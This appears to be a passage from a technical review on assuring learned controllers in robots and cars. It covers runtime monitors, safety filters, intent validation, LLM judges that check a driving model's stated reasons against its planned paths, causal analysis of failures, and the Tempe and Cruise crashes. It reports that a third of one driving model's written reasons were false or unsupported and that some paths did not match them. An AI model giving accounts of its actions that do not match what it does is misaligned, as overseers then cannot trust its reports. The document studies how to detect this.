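The requirement check usually follows an arrangement from the 1990s called Simplex. A learned controller drives the machine while a runtime monitor checks safety conditions. If a condition no longer holds, a fallback controller takes over. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes this as separating capability from authority, because the learned controller can propose anything but controls the machine only while the conditions hold. The fallback controller can be much less capable, which makes it far easier to verify. The warehouse robot's fallback controller, for example, might only brake in a straight line.

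The monitor has to switch to the fallback controller before a violation occurs. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (Nigam and Talcott, 2023) divides a machine's situation into four levels of risk: "safer", "safe", "unsafe" and "bad". The learned controller runs only at the lowest level, "safer". At "safe", the fallback controller takes over. The machine may pass through "unsafe" on the way back to "safer", but it must never reach "bad". Engineers therefore have to prove that the monitor checks often enough to detect rising risk, and that the fallback controller can return the machine to "safer" within a set time. Nigam and Talcott developed software to generate such proofs automatically.

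The warehouse robot's trigger distance must allow for how far the robot can travel between checks. The stopping distance of 1.35 m already includes the braking delay. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can travel 0.15 m at 1.5 m/s before the next check, so the fallback controller must take over when the reliable clearance falls below 1.35 + 0.15 = 1.50 m. If the monitor checked only twice a second, the trigger distance would have to be 2.10 m, and the fallback controller would interrupt the robot's work more often.

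The safe-distance rule for cars, RSS, has only two levels, since a car either keeps the distance or doesn't. A fallback controller therefore can't use the rule to act before a violation. Nigam and Talcott add levels by calculating the RSS distance for reaction times of one, two and three monitoring cycles. A car at the lowest level of risk can then misjudge the gap for two cycles before it breaks the rule.

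### Changing the command as little as possible

Replacing the controller is a drastic response to a command that is only slightly too fast. A command filter, also called a safety filter, changes the command instead. Or writes this as

$$\tilde{a}_t = \Pi_{\mathcal{A}_t^{\text{safe}}}(a_t)$$

Here *a* is the planner's command, the set below the Π contains every command that meets the current constraints, and *ã* is the command in that set closest to *a*. Suppose the warehouse robot is moving at 1.0 m/s with 1.10 m of reliable clearance, and its planner commands 1.5 m/s. SR-1 limits the speed to about 1.27 m/s, so the filter sends that speed instead.

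Which command is "closest" depends on how the designer weighs different kinds of change. If a small change in speed counts for more than a large change in steering, the filter may make the machine swerve rather than slow down. The closest command can also disrupt the machine's plan. A robot might speed up to clear a crossing before a forklift arrives, but if the filter caps its speed, it may still be in the crossing when the forklift gets there.

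Some filters use a control barrier function, which limits how quickly the machine may use up its safety margin. Let *h* be the room to spare under SR-1, which is the reliable clearance minus the stopping distance. The filter permits a command only if

$$\dot{h} + \alpha(h) \ge 0$$

where *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes and α is a function that rises with *h* and is zero when *h* is zero. With α(*h*) = 2*h*, the robot may lose 1.5 m of room per second while it has at least 0.75 m to spare, but only 0.2 m per second when it has 0.1 m. A robot that approaches a rack end at 1.5 m/s therefore has to start slowing at 0.75 m to spare. If the engineers' model of its motion is right, *h* never falls below zero.

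### Authorizing an action and recording why

Or treats each proposed action as a request for authorization and lists five possible decisions. The last column below gives what an investigator would probably need from the record in each case.

| Decision | What happens | What the record needs |
|---|---|---|
| Authorize | The machine executes the command | Room to spare under each requirement |
| Modify | A filter sends a different command | Both commands and the limit that required the change |
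| Block | The machine doesn't execute the command | The check that failed, with its values |
| Fall back | Another controller takes over | The trigger and the times at which control changed hands |
| Escalate | A person decides | What the person was shown and what they chose |

The record must also include the planner's original command. Otherwise, a planner that a separate safety system had to override, as in the CW-Net cyclist test, would look competent.

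The authorization is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. In an example from Or, a warehouse robot's planner proposes a shortcut based on an old map. A check for harmful instructions finds nothing wrong with "move to the target pallet", and the motor controller accepts the speed because it uses the same map. The result is what Or calls a silent failure, since the robot keeps running normally while it acts on wrong information about the aisle. His definition also covers actions that turn out to be harmless, if the evidence was too weak to justify them.

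A cautious check tests the action against every state consistent with the evidence. If a robot measures 1.6 m of clearance with an uncertainty of 0.3 m, the actual clearance could be as little as 1.3 m. This is less than the 1.35 m the robot needs at 1.5 m/s, so the check blocks the command.

In his review, Or proposes scoring such checks by how many invalid actions they interrupt, how many valid ones they interrupt needlessly, and how often they act in time. But his formulas count only modified, blocked and escalated actions as interruptions, so a system that correctly switched to its fallback controller every time would score zero. Experiments might have exposed this problem, but the review contains none.

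### When the situation changes before the command takes effect

A command can pass every check and still be wrong by the time the machine executes it. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assembly station whose language-model planner decides to restart a conveyor. The planner takes about a second, and an operator may then have to confirm the command. If someone pauses the line to clear a jam during that time, the restart command is still correctly written but no longer safe to execute.

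The planner sends an "action intent" instead of a bare command, stating when it made the decision, how long the decision stays valid and which conditions it relies on. A restart after a pause, for example, requires the line to be in run mode and the gripper to be open. A program called XAIR checks these conditions again before it releases the command. The plant operator can also make conditions mandatory. This proved necessary in tests, because when a planner left out the run-mode condition, XAIR released the restart after every pause.

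The conditions work like a stated reason that software can check, but they explain less. An open gripper makes a restart permissible but doesn't explain why the planner requested one. The intent also doesn't show that the planner used the gripper's state in its decision.

XAIR records its decision with a machine-readable reason. It separately records whether it authorized the command, whether the command was sent, and whether the machine reported an effect. Without such a report, XAIR leaves the effect marked as unknown, so the record doesn't treat an authorization as proof that the conveyor moved.

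The experiments mainly tested where the last check should run. The line's own controller registers a pause immediately, while XAIR works from a copy of the line's state that arrives slightly later. In some trials, D'Agati and colleagues paused a simulated line up to 200 milliseconds after submitting a restart. In others, they paused and resumed it before the restart took effect.

| Last check | Restarts while the line was paused | Restarts after a pause that had ended |
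|---|---|---|
| XAIR, on its copy | 567 of 1,100 | 277 of 1,000 |
| Line controller, on the conditions | 0 of 1,100 | 285 of 1,000 |
| Line controller, on the version number | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 |

The version number increases whenever the state of the line changes, so it shows that the line paused even if it is running again, for example after someone opened and closed a guard door while the command was waiting. The zeros follow from the design and mainly confirm that the software works as intended. The 567 shows that the delay in copying the state can matter, but the proportion depends on when the experimenters chose to pause the line.

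Version numbers can also block valid commands. When a single number covered all the data in the cell, 100 unrelated updates a second led XAIR to cancel 64% of valid commands. A number that covered only the data a command relied on prevented these cancellations. But when that data included a constantly changing pressure reading, XAIR cancelled 37% of valid commands even though the pressure never crossed its limit. A number that changed only when a condition switched between true and false led to no false cancellations.

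All these controllers were software with no real machinery attached. The researchers also analysed a production log from a job shop and found that fewer than 1% of decisions became outdated within a minute, unless the planner made them just as a machine became idle. Within an hour, 5–43% became outdated, depending on when they were made. The method is therefore most useful for commands that wait for a person or a slow model, or that depend on fast-changing data.

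### Are the written reasons true?

Software can easily check conditions such as "gripper open", but a sentence about traffic is much harder to check. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (*Drive the Thoughts*, 2026) collected 150 pairs of written reasons and planned paths from Alpamayo-1.5 as the model drove in a simulator that reconstructs scenes from real drives. Annotators judged each reason from the camera images and other information about the scene, without using the path. They called a reason reliable if its claims had visible support, the manoeuvre it proposed was safe, and the claims plausibly justified the manoeuvre.

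Fifty of the 150 reasons failed. Forty-three contained false or unsupported claims about the scene, 7 included an unsafe manoeuvre and 6 were illogical, with some failing in two ways. In one, the car was supposed to keep its distance from a vehicle ahead in its lane, but the vehicle was in the next lane. In another, the car was supposed to overtake on the left, where a car was coming the other way.

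| Decision in the written reason | Reliable |
|---|---|
| Keep lane | 61 of 75 |
| Hold a set speed | 8 of 10 |
| Follow a vehicle | 40 of 52 |
| Change lane | 16 of 42 |
| Yield | 3 of 8 |
| Accelerate to overtake | 3 of 10 |

The reasons were least reliable for manoeuvres that depend on lane layout or gaps in traffic. This is compatible with the earlier finding that Alpamayo-1.5 stopped citing objects once researchers had erased them from the images, because a model can depend on what its cameras show and still identify a vehicle's lane incorrectly.

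Yu and colleagues chose scenes for variety, so the one-third figure is not an estimate of how often the model's reasons would be unreliable in ordinary driving. One annotator labelled most of the pairs. A second independently labelled ten and agreed on the reliability of nine.

No software in the study did the grounding check. A car would need separate perception software for this, such as a detector that reports each vehicle's lane and each traffic light's colour. That detector could also be wrong, but it would be less likely to make the same mistakes as the model if it used different sensors and training data.

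### Does the path match the reason?

Yu and colleagues checked consistency using only the 100 reliable reasons. The annotators found that 26 of the paths did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. A path counted as a mismatch if, for example, the car stayed in its lane when the reason included a lane change, or only slowed down when the reason required a stop. The team then tested how well three kinds of software monitor could find these mismatches.

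The simplest monitor converts the text into standard actions using a list of 200 phrases, converts the path into standard actions using fixed thresholds on speed, acceleration and curvature, and then checks whether the actions match. The second monitor gives the text and the path to another AI model, the judge. The path is given as points 0.8 seconds apart, with the car's position, speed and acceleration at each. The judge rates the consistency of the text and the path from 1 to 5, and a rating of 1 or 2 counts as a mismatch.

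These points are measured relative to the car's initial heading, so a bend in the road can look like a sideways manoeuvre. In one scene, the stated reason was to nudge left around a rubbish bin, but the path ended 6.58 m to the right because the road curved right. Relative to the centre of its lane, the car had moved from 0.96 m on the right to 0.54 m on the left, which matched the stated reason.

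The third monitor, called lane-aware, therefore adds the car's position in its lane. It takes the possible routes from a detailed map and selects the one closest to the planned path:

$$\text{route} = \arg\min_{j} \sum_k e_{k,j}^2$$

Here *e* is the sideways distance from point *k* of the path to the centre of route *j*. The judge then receives these distances for the selected route along with the original points.

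The table gives results for the 26 mismatches and 74 matching pairs. F1 combines the share of mismatches that a monitor finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect monitor scores 1.

| Monitor | Judge | Mismatches found | Matching pairs flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | None | 9 | 13 | 0.38 |
| Path points | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 | 16 | 0.62 |
| Path points | Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | 0.61 |
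| Lane-aware | Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 0.71 |
| Lane-aware | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 0.78 |
| Lane-aware | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | 0.82 |
| Lane-aware | Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.65 |

Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, did better with lane positions than much larger models did without them. The lane-aware monitor also had adapted instructions and examples, so lane positions may not explain all of the improvement. Across the four judges, the lane-aware monitor corrected false flags on 21 different pairs. In 16 of those, the two ways of measuring sideways movement differed by at least a metre. This supports the earlier objection that judging "left" and "right" by where a path ends confuses bends with manoeuvres.

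Choosing the route that best fits the car's path could hide a wrong turn. If the stated reason is to go straight on but the car turns right, the right-turn lane fits best and the car appears perfectly centred in it. The judge also receives the change in heading, so it may still detect the mismatch.

Other errors came from missing information or overly literal judging. Qwen3.5-4B rejected a "stop" because the car was still creeping at a few centimetres per second. It also flagged a car that was supposed to keep its distance but sped up slightly, from 9.26 to 10.21 m/s. The monitor had no data on the vehicle ahead, so the judge couldn't check whether the gap was shrinking.

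### Mismatches and unsafe paths

Nine of the 100 paths were unsafe, and seven of those were mismatches. Unsafe paths made up 27% of the mismatched paths and 3% of the matching ones. The lane-aware monitor with Claude Opus 5.5 flagged all seven unsafe mismatches, but it also raised 18 false alarms among the 91 safe paths.

A more accurate judge would hardly reduce those false alarms, because a mismatch is only a rough indicator of danger. Four of the 18 came from misreading a matching pair, and the other 14 were real mismatches that happened to be harmless. A monitor whose labels always matched the annotators' would have raised 19 false alarms.

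The sample is also very small. Seven of the nine unsafe paths were mismatches, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 94%. Yu and colleagues therefore assembled another 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, ten of them mismatches. The same monitor flagged seven of the 15, and adding lane positions did not clearly help on this set.

For comparison, a simple monitor that raised an alarm when another road user was within two seconds' reach caught four of the original nine and gave 33 false alarms. Yu and colleagues describe it as a reference point and expect stronger conventional monitors to do better.

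Speed is another obstacle. Alpamayo-1.5 produces a new plan every 0.1 seconds, and each plan covers 6.4 seconds. With lane positions, the typical times per check were:

| Judge | Median time |
|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 0.10 s |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.75 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.5 s |

The phrase-list monitor took about 2 milliseconds. Qwen3.5-4B would finish its check long after the car had completed the path. Jev 1.14, which returns probabilities instead of writing text, is nearly fast enough, but it was the least accurate judge. The team ran the checks for Claude Opus 5.5, the most accurate judge, in batches, so it has no timing for that model. The times exclude preparing the lane data. Checking only some of the plans might be enough, since successive plans overlap, but nobody has established how many a car could safely skip.

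### What to do after an alarm

With 18 false alarms among 91 safe paths, a car that braked hard at every alarm would brake for about one safe path in five, and could be hit from behind. A stationary car in a live motorway lane is also a hazard, as the two fatal Tesla crashes showed, whatever made those cars stop. A drone may have to hover or land instead of stopping, and an insulin pump that stops for too long endangers its user. As Or points out, a safe stop, a backup controller and a call for human help each need their own conditions for use.

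In a factory, stopping is more often the safer choice. XAIR therefore never blocks an ordinary stop command, even if the command is old or the plant data are unavailable. A stop also cancels earlier commands to the same machine. Without this cancellation, 238 of 330 test restarts went out after a stop, and none did with it. Emergency stops bypass XAIR altogether. Never blocking a stop would be a poor rule for a car on a motorway, where a stop needs checking like any other manoeuvre.

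The exemption also affects the record. One mode writes each authorization to a log before release, but D'Agati and colleagues let stops skip that log to avoid delay. An investigator who relied on the log alone would not find the stops.

The response to a flag can depend on how likely the flag is to be correct. When the lane-aware monitor counted only the lowest rating as a mismatch, 77–88% of its flags were correct, but it found only 27–42% of the mismatches. This setting might suit a disruptive response, such as switching to a fallback controller. With a threshold of 4, the monitor found at least 92% of mismatches, but fewer than half of its flags were correct, so Yu and colleagues suggest using that setting only to log plans for later review.

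Another option is to require two alarms in a row before flagging a mismatch. In a test with Qwen3.5-4B, this raised the share of flags that were correct from 58% to 88% but cut the share of mismatches found from 88% to 60%.

A mismatch alarm doesn't show whether the reason or the path is wrong. Forcing the car to follow its text would be dangerous if the text were "overtake" and another car were approaching. A more sensible response might be to limit the speed, check the next plan, and switch to the fallback controller if the requirement check fails too. No experiment supports this yet, because Yu and colleagues tested only recorded plans, so no alarm could change the driving.

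### When the reason and the action are both wrong

Two of the nine unsafe paths matched their reasons, as did five of the 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes. The annotators had judged all seven of these reasons true and the manoeuvres they described safe, so the danger must have come from how the car planned to carry out the manoeuvres. A description such as "nudge left" gives no distance, so a car could follow it and still hit something.

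The monitors were tested under easier conditions than they would meet in service, because people had already removed the 50 unreliable reasons. Eight of those reasons accompanied unsafe paths (16%, compared with 9% of the reliable ones), so the main results left out almost half of the unsafe paths in the collection. The consistency check can also pass an unsafe action that matches its stated reason, as when a car writes "overtake" while another approaches and then pulls out as announced.

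The model produces its text and its path from the same images, so a single perception error can affect both. Suppose the warehouse robot's cameras miss a worker 1.0 m ahead. The robot writes "nobody in view, keep speed" and continues at 1.5 m/s, and the consistency check finds nothing wrong. If the SR-1 monitor measures clearance with the same cameras, it also passes the command. A laser scanner connected directly to the monitor could detect the worker and trigger the brakes. Braking at 1.0 m would be too late to prevent a collision, but it would reduce the impact speed from 1.5 m/s to about 0.4 m/s.

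Training a model to make its path match its text, as Foutter and colleagues did, could make this problem harder to spot. Such a model should produce fewer mismatches, so a larger share of its remaining unsafe paths may come with a matching reason. A consistency monitor would then raise fewer alarms, but engineers could not take that as evidence that the driving had become safer.

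## Finding the cause of a violation afterwards

No set of checks catches every unsafe action, so investigators sometimes have to work out afterwards why a machine violated a requirement. In engineering, as in law, they usually start with the but-for test, which counts an event as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. If the warehouse robot hits a rack while its brakes are worn, and sound brakes would have stopped it in time, the wear is a but-for cause.

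### When two components command the same stop

Suppose the site has another requirement, SR-2, that the robot must not stop in front of a fire exit. The planner brakes for the yellow hatching on the floor there. The robot also has an independent runtime monitor, with its own laser scanner and connection to the brakes, and a loose sheet of plastic triggers it. The planner and the monitor command a stop at the same instant, and the robot blocks the exit.

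If either the planner or the guard had not sent its command, the other's command would still have stopped the robot, so neither command passes the but-for test. An engineer who tested the commands one at a time would conclude that neither caused the stop, although nothing else stopped the robot.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of "actual cause" in 2001 that handles such cases, and updated it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proposed a third version. All of them set three conditions:

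1. The suspected cause and the outcome both happened.
2. Changing the suspected cause would have prevented the outcome, if necessary with some other facts held fixed.
3. The cause contains nothing superfluous.

The second condition does most of the work. Formally, it requires that

$$\varphi_{M,u}(X = x',\; W = w) = \text{false}$$

Here *M* is a causal model, a set of equations that determine each variable from the others, and *u* is the background situation. The formula means that the outcome φ would not occur if someone changed the suspected cause *X* to *x*′ and held the other variables *W* at *w*. The 2001 and 2005 versions let *w* differ from the actual values, within limits, but the 2015 version does not.

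In the model of the blocked exit, the robot stops if the planner or the guard commands it. Under the older versions, an investigator may suppose that the guard gave no command. The stop then depends on the planner alone, so the planner's command is a cause. The same reasoning makes the guard's command a cause. Under the 2015 version, the guard's command must stay as it was, so the robot still stops if only the planner's command is changed. Only changing both commands prevents the stop, so the two together are the cause and each is a part of it. Either way, the engineer learns that both components need repair.

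The answer changes if the planner's command arrives 20 milliseconds earlier and the brake controller ignores any later command. The but-for test still doesn't identify the planner's command as a cause, because without it the guard would have stopped the robot a moment later. But the guard's command did not operate the brakes. If the investigator holds that fact fixed and removes the planner's command, the robot drives on, so the planner's command is a cause and the guard's is not. The investigator needs a record of which command operated the brakes to reach this conclusion.

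Halpern acknowledges that he knows no way to prove a definition of cause right, only to show that it is useful. His examples show that adding a variable to the model can turn part of a cause into a cause by itself. An accident report that names a cause should therefore state which variables the investigators considered.

### Replaying the run with something changed

Investigators can search for causes by counterfactual replay. They take a recorded run, change an observation or a decision, simulate what follows, and check whether the violation disappears. For the blocked exit, they would replay the run without the hatching, then without the plastic sheet, then without both. The robot would keep moving only in the last replay.

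Simulating what would have happened if the robot had driven on instead of stopping takes more than the stored frames, because its cameras would have recorded different views. A simulator has to generate those views, and the accuracy of the result depends on how well it models the brakes, the sensors and the people nearby.

The number of replays needed grows quickly because causes can act in combination. With 10 suspected causes, each either changed or left alone, there are 1,024 combinations, and with 20 there are over a million. A 14-second recording at ten decisions a second contains 140 decisions. Even if each decision has only one alternative, changing them one at a time takes 140 replays, testing every pair takes another 9,730, and testing every group of three takes another 447,580.

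*The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and Halpern, 2014) reports that checking a suspected cause under the 2001 definition is NP-complete, even if every variable has only two values. No known method stays fast for all large models, and there is little hope of finding one. Restricting the model can help. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) shows that the check takes only polynomial time under the 2015 version of the definition for fault trees, which are diagrams of how component failures combine into a system failure. But engineers draw these trees from failures they have thought of, so a tree would probably omit an unexpected cause such as yellow paint.

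### Which part of the requirement failed, and when

Investigators can shorten the search by first locating the failure within the requirement. Suppose SR-3 says that whenever the robot detects a worker within 3 m, it must slow to 0.5 m/s or less within two seconds:

$$\Box\,(\textit{worker} \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,2]}\; v \le 0.5)$$

At 14.0 s into a run, a monitor reports that the robot has violated the combined requirement "SR-1 and SR-3". The investigator works through the formula from the outside in, using the robustness values described earlier. SR-1 had 0.2 m to spare, so the failure lies in SR-3. The investigator uses "always" to find the detection for which SR-3 was violated, at 12.0 s. The diamond means "at some moment in the next two seconds", so the investigator then finds the moment in that window when the robot came closest to meeting the limit. This was at 14.0 s, when its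 speed was 0.6 m/s and missed the limit by 0.1 m/s. If the requirement had joined two options with "or", both would have failed, and the report would have to list both.

The fault happened before the monitor reported it. The brakes take 0.2 s to act and another 0.67 s to slow the robot from 1.5 to 0.5 m/s, so the planner had to command braking by 13.13 s. It didn't do so until 13.2 s. The formula doesn't show why the planner waited, but the investigator now has to examine only the 12 decisions from 12.0 to 13.1 s instead of all 140.

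### Explaining simulated crashes

Khen Elimelech's group at King's College London applied actual causality to a car with a neural network controller in LiteRacer, a simulator in which the car follows a track with round obstacles (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026, *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*). Their method needs no access to the network's interior. An earlier method by Bartocci and colleagues used a debugger on the system's model, which may be impossible if the model is proprietary.

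The method looks for a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the crash when all the others are gone. Only obstacles that the car observed can belong to the set. A crash into a different obstacle counts as a different failure, because otherwise the software might explain an accident that never happened. The faster of the group's two algorithms works as follows:

1. It removes random groups of obstacles and reruns the simulation 100 to 300 times.
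2. It notes which removals prevented the original crash. Each obstacle gets a responsibility score of one divided by the size of the smallest such group that contains it.
3. Starting from an empty track, it adds obstacles in order of score until the original crash happens again.
4. If asked to minimize the result, it then tests every subset of those obstacles.

The group compared this with an exhaustive search on 32 crashes, eight for each number of obstacles. The table gives the median number of simulation runs.

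| Obstacles | Exhaustive search | Ranked search, 100 samples, not minimized | Ranked search, 200 samples, minimized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 105 | 237 |
| 9 | 192 | 105 | 342 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 109 | 335 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 109 | 399 |

With 15 obstacles, the minimized search needed about a third as many runs as the exhaustive search and found equally small explanations, with a median of three obstacles. The version that took only 109 runs returned a median of 9.5 obstacles, which barely narrows down the cause. Minimizing after only 100 samples took 1,261 runs, more than the exhaustive search, so taking too few samples can increase the total number of runs.

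The best saving above is about one order of magnitude, for explanations that are far too large, whereas The Brighter Side of News' *Why do self-driving cars crash?* reports the team's claim that the algorithm reduces the effort by "orders of magnitude". *Causal Repair of Learning-enabled Cyber-physical Systems* (2023) used a Halpern-Pearl model to trace violations to the behaviour of learned components and search for a repair, although the article presents the team's later work as the first use of actual causality for AI-driven cyber-physical systems.

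Removing an obstacle is a crude change, and the King's group has since refined it. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, move obstacles instead and score each one by

$$r = \frac{1}{1 + d}$$

where *d* is the size of the smallest change that involves the obstacle and prevents the crash. In one example, removing any one of five obstacles prevented the crash, so the old method gave all five a score of 1. The new scores were 0.90, 0.66 and 0.55 for the three obstacles that together reproduced the crash, and 0.38 and 0.36 for the other two. In tests on 15 kinds of track in two simulators, with 100 crashes on each, the new ranking consistently led to an explanation in fewer runs than the old one.

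Both methods identify objects in the scene, not faults in the controller. An engineer who learns that obstacles 7, 8 and 9 made the car crash knows which scene to recreate, but not what to repair. The methods also assume that only the surroundings vary between runs. If a planner samples its actions at random, the software would have to fix the random seed or repeat each test many times. A set of obstacles that is enough to cause a crash also may not be necessary for it. Elimelech and colleagues suggest that necessary sets, whose removal prevents the failure, may suit accident analysis better.

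### Dividing responsibility among several agents

Many accidents involve more than one vehicle. *Who is Responsible?* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a "degree of responsibility" for each agent involved in a collision. For each moment before the crash, the software calculates the probability of a collision if some agents had taken the safest available action while the rest repeated what they actually did. It assumes that everyone acts as safely as possible after that moment. The software repeats this for each combination of agents, adds the results over all the moments, and uses Shapley values to divide the reduction in collision probability among the agents. The same averaging method is used to score a network's inputs.

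Suppose the warehouse robot and a forklift collide at a crossing, and only one moment matters.

| Who acts safely | Probability of a collision |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1.0 |
| Robot only | 0.2 |
| Forklift only | 0.6 |
| Both | 0 |

The robot's safe action lowers the probability by 0.8 if the robot changes first and by 0.6 if the forklift has already changed. The forklift's lowers it by 0.4 or 0.2. The averages are

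$$\phi_{\text{robot}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 + 0.6) = 0.7, \qquad \phi_{\text{forklift}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.4 + 0.2) = 0.3$$

They already add up to 1, so the robot bears 70% of the responsibility and the forklift 30%.

Niu and colleagues tested the method in the CARLA driving simulator on three scenarios from NHTSA's catalogue of typical crashes.

| Crash | Degree of responsibility | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
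| A car hits a stationary pedestrian while another car drives alongside | Car 1, other car 0 | 3.0 s |
| A car making a U-turn collides with a motorcycle, with a third vehicle nearby | Car 0.5, motorcycle 0.5, third vehicle 0 | 88.5 s |
| An SUV leaving a petrol station merges into a truck | SUV 1, truck 0 | 1.6 s |

This measure is very different from legal responsibility. It splits the U-turn crash equally between the two drivers, regardless of who had the right of way, because either could have prevented the collision by stopping. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure leaves out law and convention.

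The result also depends on which alternatives the modeller allows. The truck's share is zero because the modeller gave it no option except to keep driving in its lane. If the modeller had let it brake, it might have received a share. The roads were grids of only 8 to 12 cells, and every move always succeeded. Even on eight cells, three vehicles have 512 joint positions, and six would have 262,144.

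### Tempe, 2018

Investigators combine logs with other evidence. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental software was driving, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

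The vehicle's log showed that the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 45 mph. It tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reports that the software changed its classification several times. According to the newsletter article *Blind Spot*, each change reset the tracking, so the software did not recognize that she was moving into the car's path. The article adds that 1.5 seconds before impact, the software was treating her as stationary and planned to swerve around her. It dropped the plan when it identified a moving bicycle on a collision course.

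By then, the car could have avoided the woman only by braking harder than the system allowed. Uber had designed the system not to use emergency braking just to reduce the force of an impact, and relied on the operator to act instead. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The car seems to have lacked requirements to slow down for anything that might enter its lane, however the software classified it, and to brake as hard as possible once a collision was unavoidable. A monitor for a requirement about "pedestrians" might never have triggered, because the software never classified her as one.

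The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, the woman's crossing away from a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak oversight. The NTSB also made a but-for finding, concluding that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. According to Fortune (2019), Uber made a similar finding about its own software, telling the NTSB that its revised system would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact.

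At 45 mph, the car would then have been about 80 m away, and moderate braking at 4 m/s² would have stopped it in about 50 m. Braking would therefore have helped, but Uber's claim also assumes that the new software would have recognized the woman in time, which is less certain. If both findings are right, the operator's distraction and the old software were both but-for causes. The but-for test doesn't rank them, so the label "probable cause" reflects the NTSB's judgement.

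The driving log could not show where the operator was looking, so the NTSB relied on video from a camera inside the car. A list of the classifier's changing labels also cannot show which features of the sensor data caused the changes.

### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and then started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

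Cruise commissioned two investigations. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical cause, in a redacted report of 86 pages (Koopman, 2024). Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's finding that the car's sensors detected the Nissan hitting the woman, and that the car slowed slightly just before it hit her too. According to Electrek (2024), the software then mistook a frontal impact for a side collision, misjudged the car's own position and failed to detect where the woman was. The car drove on at up to 7.7 mph when it should have made an emergency stop.

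Pulling over is a sensible response to a minor side collision, so the car appears to have followed a reasonable rule after misclassifying the collision. It lacked a requirement to stay still after hitting a person until it had located them. That requirement would also have to apply when the software cannot classify what the car hit with confidence, or the same misclassification would disable it.

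The wrong collision type and the wrong position may have been like the two stop commands at the fire exit, each sufficient on its own. If either error alone was enough to make the car drive on, correcting just one would not have kept it still, and neither would pass the but-for test. If the car needed both errors to drive on, each would pass. Engineers could find out by correcting each error separately in the stored data and replaying the decision. If either error alone was enough, they would have to fix both.

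The crash also shows why investigators must say which outcome they are explaining. The Nissan was a but-for cause of everything that followed, but the Cruise car's decision to pull over was also a cause of the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders were so intent on correcting reports blaming their car for the first collision that they left out other important information. In their first meetings with regulators, they played or tried to play a video that showed the dragging, but they did not point it out.

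Some questions remained open after both investigations. Fortune (2024) reports that nobody could establish exactly what Cruise's remote assistance team saw that evening. Quinn Emanuel could tell which employees had opened the incident database, but not whether they had looked at the photos that showed the car had moved. The firm did not interview the regulators. The NTSB did not work for Cruise or its parent company, General Motors, but Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both, and that the firm's report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

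| | Tempe | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| What the logs revealed | Early detection, changing labels, no correct prediction of her path | Wrong collision type, wrong position, decision to pull over |
| Requirement that seems to have been missing | Slow down for any object that may enter the lane; brake even if a crash is unavoidable | Stay still after hitting a person until the car has located them |
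| What the logs could not show | Where the operator was looking | What remote staff saw |
| Who investigated | An independent agency | Firms that the company hired |

### The same crashes with an end-to-end network

Suppose a single network had driven both cars, turning sensor data directly into a path. The logs would still contain speeds, braking and steering, and the cabin video would still show the distracted operator. But the logs might not contain the labels, predicted paths or collision type that led to most of the findings about the software.

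Counterfactual replay could recover some of this, since it needs only the controller's inputs and outputs. For the Tempe crash, engineers could erase the woman from the sensor data and compare the network's planned paths with and without her. If the paths were identical until 1.5 seconds before impact, her presence had no effect on the plan before then. That time would be a rough substitute for the detection time in the NTSB's report. It would not show whether the network had failed to detect her or had detected her but treated her as no threat. Removing only the bicycle or moving her to a crosswalk might help. If the car braked in time without the bicycle, the engineers would have a specific weakness to investigate. But they would have to edit the camera and laser data consistently, or the network might react to the mismatch.

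The San Francisco crash would be harder to analyse this way. An end-to-end network may have no internal category for a side collision, so engineers could only vary the impact data and see which changes kept the car still. Recordings of human driving presumably contain few or no examples of what to do when a person is under the car. The missing requirement would then be a gap in the training data, which engineers could not find in any log from the night of the crash.

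Repairing a neural network would also provide weaker evidence of a crash's cause than repairing a modular system. In a modular system, engineers can correct one rule, leave everything else unchanged and replay the crash, whereas retraining a network can change all its weights at once. If the retrained network avoids the crash, that doesn't confirm the engineers' diagnosis, because the retraining may have changed something unrelated to the fault they meant to fix.

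## What explanation cannot do for a learned controller in the physical world

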